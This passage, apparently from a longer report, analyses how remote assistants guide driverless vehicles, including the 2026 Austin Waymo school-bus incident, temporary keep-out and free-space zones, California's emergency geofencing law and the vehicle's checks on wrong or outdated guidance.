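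The empty Waymo came from the opposite direction in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) places it behind the bus, which contradicts the NTSB. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the right eastbound lane. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

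The vehicle had correctly stopped, and would have been fine if nobody had answered. Its path was clear when it set off, so its collision checks were not triggered.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no, but its account makes some explanations less likely. Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated picture. Even a picture several seconds old should have shown the bus's arms out, because the Waymo had stopped for the bus, at least one more car had gone by before the answer came, and the arms were still out when the Waymo left. The office also asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Waymo's policy of accepting local licences applies to its overseas staff, and this assistant was in Michigan.

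The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It combines a question about class (is this a school bus?) with one about state (are its signals active?), and the reply is "no" if the answer to either is "no". An assistant who mistook the bus for another kind of bus, or who looked at the wrong vehicle, would have given the same answer as one who overlooked the lights. Asking two separate questions would take a few seconds longer but would show which part the assistant got wrong. The cars driving past may also have led the assistant to think the bus wasn't loading. Both explanations are guesses until the NTSB publishes more.

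The case came after a recall meant to stop this kind of violation. In October 2025, NHTSA had opened an investigation into an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle stopped for the bus, then drove round the front of it near pupils getting off. Waymo's software has features that keep a vehicle from obstructing buses. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a change to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour led some vehicles waiting for a school bus to determine that they were in its way and move off. Waymo installed a correction in 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

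That correction concerned the software's own reasoning. On 12 January, the vehicle moved off after a person had supplied a false fact, and better reasoning about obstruction wouldn't have prevented that. But remote assistance probably doesn't explain most of the violations. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that Waymo's recall explanation doesn't match the videos, many of which show vehicles that never visibly stopped or even slowed. Those vehicles are also very unlikely to have been waiting for an assistant's answer.

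The Austin school district had confirmed 24 violations by 20 January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after the correction (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it.

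None of this later news explains why the assistant answered as it did. The NTSB's account is still preliminary, and Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### How much a "no" is worth

A vehicle that asks about a bus usually already has its own estimate. Bayes' rule shows how it should combine that estimate with the assistant's answer. The numbers here are invented because Waymo has not published its vehicles' estimates or its assistants' error rates.

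Suppose the vehicle puts the probability that the signals are active at 0.7. When they are active, the assistant wrongly says no 3% of the time. When they are off, the assistant rightly says no 98% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is

$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{no})=\frac{0.03\times 0.7}{0.03\times 0.7+0.98\times 0.3}=\frac{0.021}{0.315}=\frac{1}{15}$$

In 1,000 such requests, the school bus's signals are active in 700, and the assistant wrongly answers no in 21 of those. The signals are off in the other 300, and the assistant correctly answers no in 294. Although the assistant is right at least 97% of the time in both cases, 21 of the 315 "no" answers, or one in 15, send the vehicle past a school bus with active signals.

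The result depends heavily on the vehicle's initial estimate. If the initial probability had been only 0.1, the same "no" would leave a chance of 1 in 295. Software that replaces its own estimate with the assistant's answer treats these two cases alike and discards a good reason for caution.

Whether a 1 in 15 chance is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to pass a loading school bus, which could kill a child, than to wait a minute or two. If the developers consider the violation about 1,000 times as bad as the wait, the vehicle should go only when the chance of active signals is below roughly 1 in 1,000. If the vehicle starts from a probability of 0.7 and relies on one answer, the assistant could wrongly say no for only about one in 2,400 buses with active signals. It would be unwise to expect that accuracy from anyone who answers routine questions in a few seconds.

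Asking a second assistant helps, but less than it first appears.

| What the vehicle has to go on | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 7 in 10 |
| One "no" | 1 in 15 |
| Two noes from assistants whose mistakes are independent | 1 in 458 |
| Two noes, if the second assistant repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes | 1 in 47 |

The last row is more realistic because both assistants would see the same video, with the same glare or van in front of the stop arm. Vehicles also request help with views that their software has trouble classifying, and many of those may be hard for people too. An error rate from a training course could therefore be too low.

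The easier remedy is to change how the vehicle acts on the answers. A "yes" can keep it in place immediately, since a mistaken "yes" only causes a delay. A "no" could prompt it to look again and drive off only when its own estimate has also fallen. Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The vehicle would then not need to ask about the bus's state. It would sometimes wait for a bus that had only parked or broken down, but an assistant could deal with that later.

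### Software without an object list

Everything so far assumes that the vehicle keeps a description of its surroundings that a person can edit. A modular ADS does, because its perception stage gives the planner a list of objects and a grid. An end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions, may have no such list. Its response to the box is spread over a great many internal numbers, and nobody can pick out the ones that represent the box and tag them as ignored. Feiler and Diermeyer noted in 2021 that end-to-end designs generally lack the interface their method needs. Modular designs were more common in research at the time, but *BLUE* (2026) describes autonomous driving as having since moved towards end-to-end models.

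It is less clear how far the companies have adopted end-to-end learning. Koopman speculates that Waymo's school bus trouble came with a major shift to it, and adds that the company has been cagey about the change. Waymo's assistants see a 3D scene of what the ADS has perceived, so the software evidently produces some description of objects. But a model can produce a description for people to look at without using it to drive, in which case deleting an object's box from the scene would not change how the vehicle drives.

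One substitute is to tell the model in words. Vision-language-action models take text and camera images as input and output driving actions, so an assistant could in principle type "the box is empty, drive over it". *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) tested something close to this. It added a passenger's instruction to the prompt of OpenEMMA, an open-source model, along with a direction to follow the instruction unless it was unsafe. It then measured how far the model's planned trajectory was from the human driver's actual trajectory in 849 recorded scenes.

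Instructions cut the average error by 98.7%, but nearly all of that reduction came from about twenty scenes in which the model had planned impossible routes without an instruction. Excluding these extreme cases, the average error was 2.88 metres with no instruction and 2.93 metres with one, so a typical instruction made the plan slightly worse. The best-phrased instruction for each scene reduced the error to 2.73 metres. Instructions of up to four words did worst, raising the error by about 11%. This matters for remote assistance, where a busy assistant might well type something as short as "ignore the box". However, the study's instructions were about where to drive, not what an object was, and the researchers used a small model that other systems have since outperformed.

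A model may also appear to follow an instruction when it would have done the same thing anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running each scene twice, with two safe but opposite instructions, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left passes half of the individual runs but none of the pairs. Across the main systems tested in the CARLA simulator, 93.2% of the successful runs were in scenes where the model failed under the opposite instruction. In a separate set of scenes reconstructed from real roads, the model Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road but completed no pairs.

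The same test would suit corrections. Developers could show a model the same street twice, telling it once that the box is empty and once that the box is full of bricks. If it drives over the box both times, the correction has no effect and the model is dangerous. If it stops both times, the assistant can't help it. You et al. tested requests for manoeuvres, not corrected facts, but their results give little reason to assume that such a correction would work. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists measuring instruction following faithfully as one of the field's unsolved problems. *MTRDrive* (2025) reports that models trained on recorded driving often struggle with objects that aren't there and with unfamiliar situations, which are the two main reasons for asking a person.

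Software could also make some corrections without a person. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a module that adjusts a learned perception system's output while the vehicle drives, such as the estimated distance to the car in front. This could reduce the number of requests to remote assistants, but it doesn't solve the problem of end-to-end models, because the module, like a remote assistant, needs a separate estimate to adjust.

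A company could instead run an ordinary object detector beside the end-to-end model and let the detector stop the vehicle when it finds an obstacle. An assistant could then correct the detector much as Feiler and Diermeyer propose, which would free a vehicle that the detector had stopped. If the model itself would not drive over the box, clearing the detector's list would make no difference. This arrangement is better at holding a vehicle back than at sending it forward, since the detector can keep the vehicle out of an area the assistant has marked as closed, even if the model would drive into it.

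## Marking temporary zones to avoid or to use

A temporary zone is an area marked as closed or open to the vehicle for a limited time. A keep-out zone might cover the coned-off lane around a lorry, while a free-space zone might let the vehicle use a hard shoulder. Because the zone applies to the ground rather than an object, it stays in force when the vehicle's sensors lose sight of the cones. A company can also send the zone to vehicles that haven't asked for help, so one decision can change how a whole fleet drives.

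### What a zone contains

The ADS needs more information about a zone than its outline. Companies have said little about how they store zones, so this table is based on the information the software would need. The times and distances are invented.

| Part of the zone | On the example street | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | The right-hand lane, from 5 metres before the first cone to 5 metres past the last | The vehicle returns to the lane too early |
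| Type | Keep-out | The vehicle can't tell whether to avoid the area or use it |
| Start | 10:40 | A closure planned for tonight blocks the street this morning |
| Expiry | 11:40, unless somebody extends it | The zone outlasts the cones |
| Author | The assistant who answered the request | Nobody knows whom to ask when a later vehicle finds the lane open |
| Recipients | Every vehicle due to use the street in the next hour | Each vehicle has to ask again |

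A zone can enter the software in several ways:

- **Blocked cells.** The software marks every cell of the occupancy grid inside the outline as occupied, and the planner steers round the area as it would round a wall. With the 15 cm cells in Schitz's grids, a zone 20 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 3,100 cells. The outline can have any shape, but those grids end about 115 metres from the vehicle, so the zone affects its driving only at close range.
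- **A closed lane.** The software marks a stretch of lane in the vehicle's detailed map as closed, and the vehicle can change lanes long before the cones come into view. If the map divides the lane into 100-metre stretches, however, closing one of them to block 20 metres also rules out 80 metres of free road.
- **A higher route cost.** The route planner adds a penalty to every street in the zone. If the direct street takes 4 minutes and the detour takes 9, a penalty of 6 minutes sends the vehicle round, but a penalty of 3 does not. A vehicle can still enter to collect a passenger.

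Blocked cells and closed lanes usually act as bans. If a zone only carries a penalty, the vehicle may still drive through it when other factors outweigh that penalty, which is useful for a congested street but dangerous for one where people are working.

### Keep-out zones and free-space zones

A keep-out zone reduces the planner's options, while a free-space zone adds to them. If an assistant closes the wrong street, vehicles take longer routes and some passengers wait, but opening the wrong strip of ground may lead a vehicle to drive into a trench.

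The danger of a free-space zone depends on what it overrides. If it only lifts a rule, such as the ban on using the hard shoulder, the vehicle still detects obstacles and stops for a broken-down motorcycle. If it also overrides the sensors, as Feiler and Diermeyer's ignore polygon does, only the assistant can notice the motorcycle. Even when the zone only lifts a rule, the assistant has to check the ground for holes, which are harder to detect than objects standing on the road.

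A company can therefore let any trained assistant publish a keep-out zone immediately and have somebody check it afterwards, but a free-space zone should cover only one strip, for one vehicle and one manoeuvre. Where the two overlap, the keep-out zone should take priority.

Keep-out zones can also create hazards. On a narrow street, a vehicle that may not use its own lane has to use the oncoming one. A new zone may also cover the vehicle's current position. If the software then treats all the ground around the vehicle as blocked, the vehicle will stop in the place it was supposed to avoid, so developers need a separate rule for leaving a zone.

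### A lane that is 30 centimetres too narrow

The smallest zones apply to one vehicle at one scene. In Waymo's example, a vehicle sends a query about which lane some cones are meant to close. If the remote assistant answers that it is the right lane, that lane becomes a keep-out zone without anyone drawing it. The answer doesn't give the length of the closure, so the ADS still has to work out from the cones where it ends. Drawing an outline takes longer but can close part of a lane.

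Suppose the lorry on the example street has left and taken its cones with it, but the box was full after all and has burst. Its contents cover 1.5 metres of the right-hand lane, which is 3.5 metres wide. The assistant marks the debris as a keep-out zone, and the software adds a safety margin of 0.3 metres. The remaining width is

$$3.5-1.5-0.3=1.7\ \text{metres}$$

The vehicle is 2.0 metres wide, so it can pass only by crossing the centre line by at least 0.3 metres. If the line is solid, the vehicle will stop behind the debris even though the assistant has marked everything correctly. The assistant therefore also has to give it permission to cross the line.

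That permission can be a small free-space zone, such as a strip half a metre wide on the far side of the line, running the length of the debris. The zone lifts the rule against crossing the line, but the vehicle still uses its sensors to check for oncoming traffic. If the other lane is also 3.5 metres wide, an oncoming car still has 3.2 metres, which is far better than meeting a driverless vehicle in the middle of its lane.

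The debris warning and the permission to cross should arrive in one message but expire separately. The debris may lie there all afternoon, so every later vehicle should receive the warning. The permission should end after one crossing, because the next vehicle will meet different traffic.

As with the ignore polygon, the assistant should let the vehicle come closer before drawing the zone, because small clicking errors shift the outline more at a distance. Clicking half a degree too far to one side moves the edge by 9 cm at 10 metres, but by 35 cm at 40 metres, which is more than the whole margin. If the assistant marked the debris 35 cm too narrow, the software would calculate a usable width of 2.05 metres, and the vehicle would try to stay in its lane and pass the debris with no clearance.

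### Sharing a closure with the fleet

Once one vehicle has found a closure, marking it can keep others from driving to it. Suppose one of a company's vehicles reaches a closed freeway ramp every three minutes. If the closure is marked ten minutes after the first vehicle arrives, three more will have reached the ramp, whereas none will have if it is marked within two minutes. A rough outline published quickly is therefore often better than an exact one published late, at least for keep-out zones.

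Sharing zones between vehicles also spreads mistakes. If a keep-out zone is wrong, every vehicle that would have used the street takes a detour, which a company can usually tolerate. Sharing a free-space zone is much riskier, because one vehicle's safe drive along a hard shoulder is poor evidence that the shoulder will be empty for the next.

Waymo has restricted its whole fleet in a similar way because of floods. On faster roads, its software could let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. According to a recall letter from NHTSA, the interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on the service and update the vehicles' maps, and every affected vehicle had received it by 20 April 2026. The letter does not describe the map changes. An update like this suits a road that floods in every storm, but it suits a one-night lane closure only if the company can send it within minutes.

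### Waymo's vehicles in freeway construction zones

In 2026, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The Washington Times (2026) describes the early cases, citing a report to NHTSA. In the Phoenix area, vehicles passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles (*Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

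The restrictions and corrections did not end the problem. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a report by the Bay Area public broadcaster KQED, describes three Waymo vehicles entering an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in November. In a separate incident, a vehicle appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway police hold back the traffic behind them. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

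The California DMV called the driving an "imminent hazard". Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new regulations, defines this as a condition in which severe injury is substantially likely unless the department restricts operations before it can finish investigating. The finding therefore does not imply that anybody was hurt.

The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted them in California. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

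In its statement to KQED, the DMV attributed the restriction to incursions by the vehicles and didn't mention remote assistants. A vehicle that fails to recognize a closure won't request help with it, so the keep-out zone would have to come from another source, such as another vehicle's report or the agency that closed the road.

But a zone might not have been enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the June recall, gives two reasons a vehicle may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed. It may fail to recognise the zone, or it may wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A marked zone supplies the information missing in the first case. In the second, the vehicle could know about the closure and still drive in, if the zone only adds a penalty for entering and the software gives another hazard a larger one.

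An absolute ban would prevent this but could cause a different crash. If a lorry swerves towards the vehicle, an empty coned-off lane may be the safest place to go. The route planner could always avoid the closed lane, while the software that handles sudden hazards could still use it as a last resort. A vehicle that enters the lane needs to slow down at once and leave or stop, because people may be working a few metres ahead.

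### Closures that road agencies publish

Insurance Journal describes the construction zones in the June recall as "pre-planned", so the closures were scheduled before the vehicles arrived. Road agencies publish such schedules as data feeds that software can read. Many American agencies use a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, whose entries can give a closure's location, start and end times, and affected lanes.

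Much of the older technology for warning drivers is less exact. A presentation from FHWA, the US federal highway agency, describes geofencing, which links a message to an area on the map. In one example, a driver's phone receives an alert about a closure within a 10-mile radius. That circle covers 314 square miles, more than six times the land area of San Francisco. The alert is still useful to a person, who will look out for cones. An ADS that treated the circle as a keep-out zone would shut down the service, so it needs the closure's road, direction and lane.

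California's DMV rules for deployed vehicles require a company to certify that it continually updates its maps as the roads change, and that its process considers "reliable public information, when appropriate". The rules don't require any particular feed, so a company could meet this wording with a feed that it reads every minute or a bulletin that somebody reads every morning.

A feed also lists planned closures, and road crews don't always keep to the plan. If the feed closes a lane from 9 pm but the crew sets out cones at 8:30, the vehicles have to recognise the closure unaided for half an hour. If rain cancels the work, they may detour around an open road all night.

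The feed and the sensors therefore work best together. Suppose the sensors miss 2% of closures, the feed misses 10%, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 closures, the sensors alone would miss 20. If the vehicle keeps out whenever either source reports a closure, it would miss 2, but it would also make more unnecessary detours. The errors are more likely to be independent here than when two assistants watch the same video, because glare on a camera is largely unrelated to a mistake in a contractor's schedule.

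### A district without power

The largest zones cover whole districts. For example, Waymo added a marking for blackout areas after the power cut of December 2025. The marking gives the vehicles more context, so they send fewer requests about traffic lights that are out.

A blackout zone changes what the vehicle should expect at a junction, since a signal that looks dead in a blackout very probably is. It does not close or open any road. However, a mistake in marking the zone could have consequences more like those of a mistaken free-space zone, because the marking can remove a check that the vehicle would otherwise make.

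Suppose power returns to half of the district while the marking still covers all of it. At the invented error rates used earlier for an ordinary day, about one in eleven signals that the ADS reports as dead is working. Before the blackout, the vehicle would have asked an assistant about every signal reported as dead. If the marking lets it proceed without asking, it could run a red light in the half where power is back.

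The outline should therefore shrink as the power comes back. Vehicles still drive through a zone marked as a blackout, so they can report which signals are lit. If several vehicles detect working signals at the same junction, software could remove that junction from the zone without waiting for a person to redraw the outline. Waymo's filing does not specify who draws the region or what ends the marking.

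### Emergency zones in California

Since 1 July 2026, people outside the company have also been able to create keep-out zones in California. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, in the version published by FindLaw, lets emergency response officials send a company an "emergency geofencing message". These officials include dispatchers, police officers and first responders. The procedure is short:

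1. The official identifies a location by street address, junction, coordinates or any other customary means, and gives an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
2. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. If the emergency lasts longer than expected, an official can extend the duration.

The law gives the company two minutes to instruct its vehicles but sets no deadline for them to leave. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers a mile in two minutes, so one several streets away when the official sends the message could reach the fire before the company has to act.

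The message may also not give the boundaries of the area to avoid. If it names only a junction, the company has to decide whether to close just the junction or the surrounding blocks as well. If the closed area is too small, vehicles will meet the hoses and ambulances round the corner. The company has less to guess when the official names the streets at the edges of the area.

Leaving a zone can be more dangerous than avoiding it in the first place. In a December 2025 letter to the DMV, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) described an overturned car near a freeway on-ramp with injured people inside. Five or six driverless vehicles were stopped close by, where any movement could have caused further injuries. The firefighters could not tell whether the vehicles would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

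An instruction to leave might have set vehicles in that position moving among the casualties. The same law provides a better tool, a dedicated telephone line that companies must answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A sensible order would be to hold the vehicles nearest the scene, keep the others out, and then bring the nearest ones out individually.

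The law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action, so planned roadworks don't qualify. On an ordinary reading, a motorcade that the police have spent days preparing for doesn't qualify either. SFMTA reports that officers escorting dignitaries have had to stop a motorcycle in front of each driverless vehicle to keep it from moving. Officers also frequently report vehicles pulling round them as they try to close a lane, although these cases are difficult to document, according to the letter. A company could help by marking a motorcade's route in advance, if the police were willing to share it.

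### Who removes a zone

The California DMV's first draft of its rule kept an emergency zone in force until the agency that had requested it cleared it. In June 2025, SFMTA (2025) objected that this would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time, whereas under the law a zone lapses unless somebody extends it. The DMV accepted such comments and rewrote the rule to match the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

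If a busy official has to clear the zone and forgets, it stays in force after the fire engines have left, and vehicles take needless detours. If the zone expires automatically and the official forgets to extend it, vehicles may return while the firefighters are still working. The second mistake is more dangerous, but the vehicles can still detect the fire engines themselves, and the official has to remember only when an emergency outlasts the time limit.

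For an ordinary closure, a company can compare the effects of lifting the zone too early and too late. Suppose 30 vehicles an hour would use a street and the detour takes each of them 4 extra minutes. If the zone stays in force for ten hours after the crew leaves, the detours add 20 hours of unnecessary driving. If the zone ends an hour too soon, 30 vehicles reach the closure without warning. If one vehicle in 100 fails to recognise the closure, an average of 0.3 vehicles would enter the closed area.

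With these invented numbers, leaving the zone in place overnight is worthwhile if preventing one incursion is worth more than about 67 hours of driving. That is clearly true on a freeway with people working behind the cones, but probably not on a side street where a skip occupies part of the lane, so a short expiry would be better there.

A company could avoid much of this guesswork if it knew when the road had reopened, but a keep-out zone over a whole street excludes the vehicles that could report it. Vehicles on the cross streets may be able to see whether the cones are gone. Near the expected end of the closure, the company could also replace the ban with a high routing penalty and send one empty vehicle to the edge of the zone, where an assistant could look down the street through the vehicle's cameras.

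Whether the company can remove a zone early depends on who created it. If an assistant closed a lane, that assistant or a colleague on a later shift can reopen it. The company can't remove an emergency zone early, because the regulations keep it in place for the duration the official gave. The law lets officials extend that duration but doesn't mention shortening it, so an official who is unsure how long a fire will last does better to ask for one hour and extend it than to ask for six.

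## Whether the vehicle can catch wrong or outdated guidance

Guidance can be wrong from the start or become outdated. A lane change that an assistant has approved may be out of date within seconds, while a zone with an expiry time lapses when that time passes. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but how well a vehicle can do this depends on the kind of guidance. It can check a drawn path against what its sensors detect, but a corrected label changes the information it would use for that check.

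### From the answer to the movement

The companies describe their checks only briefly. Taken together, their accounts suggest four questions for the software:

1. Is the guidance still valid? The vehicle checks the sender and the age of the message. May Mobility's system blocks unauthorised commands as well as expired ones.
2. Is the path clear now? The planner compares the guidance with current sensor data. According to Motional's letter, its ADS does this "at the moment of execution" and won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path.
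3. Does the manoeuvre break a fixed rule? Developers can set limits that no assistant may lift, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people.
4. What should the vehicle do if the guidance fails a check or the connection drops? It may wait, ask again or find a safe place to stop.

The check for a clear path has to continue while the vehicle moves. Suppose the vehicle needs 31 metres of the left-hand lane to pass the lorry and drives at 3 m/s. It spends just over 10 seconds in that lane, and an oncoming car at 10 m/s covers 103 metres in that time. To be sure of leaving the lane before the car arrives, the vehicle would need 134 metres of clear road when it sets off, and the lorry may hide some of it. If a car appears when the vehicle is halfway past, the ADS can brake or back up, but it then depends on the other driver to stop as well.

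Germany's road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended to May 2026, makes some of these checks a legal duty. A driverless vehicle must check any manoeuvre that its remote supervisor sets. If the manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. It is then largely up to the supervisor whether the vehicle breaks the rule.

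### How old an answer is

A remote assistant's answer starts to go out of date as soon as the vehicle sends the image it is based on. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected companies' figures for latency, the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Usual latency, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
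| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Waymo's are medians and May Mobility's is a general range. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The remote driving figure doesn't apply to remote assistance, because a remote driver steers continuously while an assistant answers once.

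Suppose a Waymo vehicle on the example street asks an assistant in the Philippines whether it may use the left-hand lane. The picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the assistant takes 5 seconds to answer, and the answer takes 250 milliseconds to return. In those 5.5 seconds, an oncoming car at 10 m/s travels 55 metres, of which only 5 are due to the connection delay. Moving the assistant to an American centre would shorten that distance by 2 metres, while halving the time the assistant takes to answer would shorten it by 25.

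The assistant should take a last look at the live video before answering rather than rush, which would cause other mistakes. If the assistant checks the oncoming lane one second before clicking, the picture will be 1.5 seconds old when the answer arrives, and the car will have moved 15 metres in that time.

The vehicle should also measure an answer's age from when the picture the assistant used was taken. If it measures from when the assistant clicks, an answer based on a five-second-old picture appears to be a quarter of a second old. No single time limit suits every situation, because five seconds is too long for a yellow light and needlessly short for a parked lorry. The software could instead attach a condition to the answer, so that permission to pass lapses if the lorry moves.

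At least one assistant has given outdated guidance at a traffic light. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises a case from the engineer Missy Cummings, in which a Waymo assistant told a car to turn left. The traffic light looked yellow in the video but had already turned red. (This may be the January 2024 case with the moped, although Waymo's crash report for that one has the vehicle waiting at a red light before it moved.)

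A slow connection alone would rarely produce such an error, though Cummings uses the case to illustrate slow connections. If a yellow light lasts four seconds and the video is 250 milliseconds behind, the real light is red for about 6% of the time that the screen shows yellow. If the assistant takes five seconds to answer, the light will always have turned red by then. The vehicle's cameras had a more recent view of the light than the assistant did, so the software could have compared the two views before the vehicle set off.

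### Which mistakes the checks catch

A vehicle is generally better at noticing that the street has changed since the answer than at noticing that the answer was wrong.

| Kind of guidance | If the street has changed | If the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre confirmation | The vehicle can detect new traffic in its way | The vehicle detects a collision risk but may miss a broken traffic rule |
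| Choice of a candidate path | The vehicle can detect a new obstacle on the path | The check repeats any error in the data behind the path |
| Drawn path | The vehicle can detect a new obstacle on the path | The vehicle can refuse a path through anything its sensors detect |
| Object reclassification | The vehicle can cancel the correction if it keeps watching the object | The check may rely on the wrong correction |
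| Keep-out zone | The vehicle can report that the cones have gone, if it gets close enough | The vehicle usually just takes a detour |
| Free-space zone | The vehicle can stop for a new obstacle, unless the zone overrides its sensors | The vehicle may miss a hole or soft ground |

The vehicle can check a drawn path more independently than any other type of guidance. The assistant draws the path from video, the vehicle tests it against its own perception, and an accident requires both to be wrong about the same thing. Suppose an assistant draws one path in 200 through a real obstacle, and the vehicle's sensors miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the errors are independent, one path in 200,000 gets through. But vehicles ask for help in difficult scenes, where their sensors might miss one obstacle in 20. One path in 4,000 would then get through, which is still a twentieth of the rate with the assistant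 alone.

If the assistant instead mistakenly tells the vehicle to ignore a real obstacle, and does so equally often, the vehicle drives at the obstacle once in every 200 cases. The vehicle may have perceived the obstacle correctly, but the assistant has made its planner disregard it. These error rates are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on them.

The assistant provides the independent check on a candidate path. The software has already tested the path against its occupancy grid, so a second test mainly catches changes since the first. If the sensors missed barrier tape, neither the path nor the tests will account for it, and only the assistant is likely to notice.

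A remote assistant's permission can lift the rule that would have stopped the vehicle from following wrong guidance. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example from the industry guideline in which temporary lane markings lead onto a hard shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive, and the ADS asks for confirmation before following them. If the assistant misreads the markings and agrees, the vehicle can't reject the answer for breaking the rule about shoulders, because the answer was meant to lift that rule, but it can still refuse to hit a car parked there.

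A rule that the assistant cannot lift may still depend on a fact that the assistant supplies. In the Austin school bus case, an assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question about active signals. The rule against passing a loading bus stayed in force, but the answer indicated that it didn't apply. The check for a clear path didn't help either, because nothing blocked the way.

Waymo had described this separation between avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law a month earlier, in its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA. The report concerned vehicles that had driven past school buses because of a software fault, not a wrong answer from an assistant. Waymo stated that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions had "remained fully functional". Working sensors lower the chance of hitting a child who is already in view. But drivers have to stop for a school bus partly because children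 may run out from behind it, so a vehicle that passes the bus and relies on braking loses some of the safety margin the law was meant to provide.

### After a refusal or a lost connection

A vehicle that refuses guidance still has its original problem, and the assistant may try again in a way that weakens the check. Suppose a vehicle refuses a path because it runs over the cardboard box. The assistant thinks this is a false alarm, marks the box as something to ignore and sends the same path again. The vehicle now accepts it, although the street hasn't changed. This solves the problem if the box is empty, but if the box is full, the assistant has overruled a correct refusal.

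Developers could treat a vehicle's refusal of guidance as a reason to check the assistant's next answer more carefully. For example, an assistant who wants to reclassify an object that has just caused a refusal might first have to look at it from another camera or get a colleague to agree.

If the connection fails, the companies generally have the vehicle stop somewhere safe. Nuro's vehicles automatically enter a safe state after a total loss of connection. Waymo's can keep driving to find a place to pull over, and Waymo instructs its assistants to escalate when latency becomes significant. German law also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition when the radio link to the supervisor breaks.

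Markey's office sees this as a concession that the vehicles depend on people. The office argues that the vehicle stops work until a connection returns, and that the companies assume it can get off the road without guidance. The second point is stronger. The stop is weak evidence of dependence, because a company may sensibly withdraw a vehicle it can't reach even if the vehicle could drive on. But a vehicle that has asked for help because it is boxed in behind a lorry may have no safe place within reach, and would then have to stay where it is.

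If the vehicle loses its connection while beside the lorry in the oncoming lane, stopping immediately would be a poor choice. A vehicle that has received the whole path can finish passing, relying on its own checks. One that requires continuous approval, as in the system by Le Large and colleagues, needs a separate rule for finishing or backing out.

Pulling over can be dangerous. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* discusses a crash in which a robotaxi run by the former company Cruise pulled over without waiting for instructions and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Koopman asks how people would judge a remote assistant who had told the vehicle to pull over and ignored signs that somebody was underneath. An assistant with time to look might have prevented the dragging, but would have shared responsibility for it after giving the wrong answer. Waymo told the senator that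 its ADS will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not a person confirms it, so it is important that the software can tell whether anyone is under or beside the vehicle.

### What the companies promise

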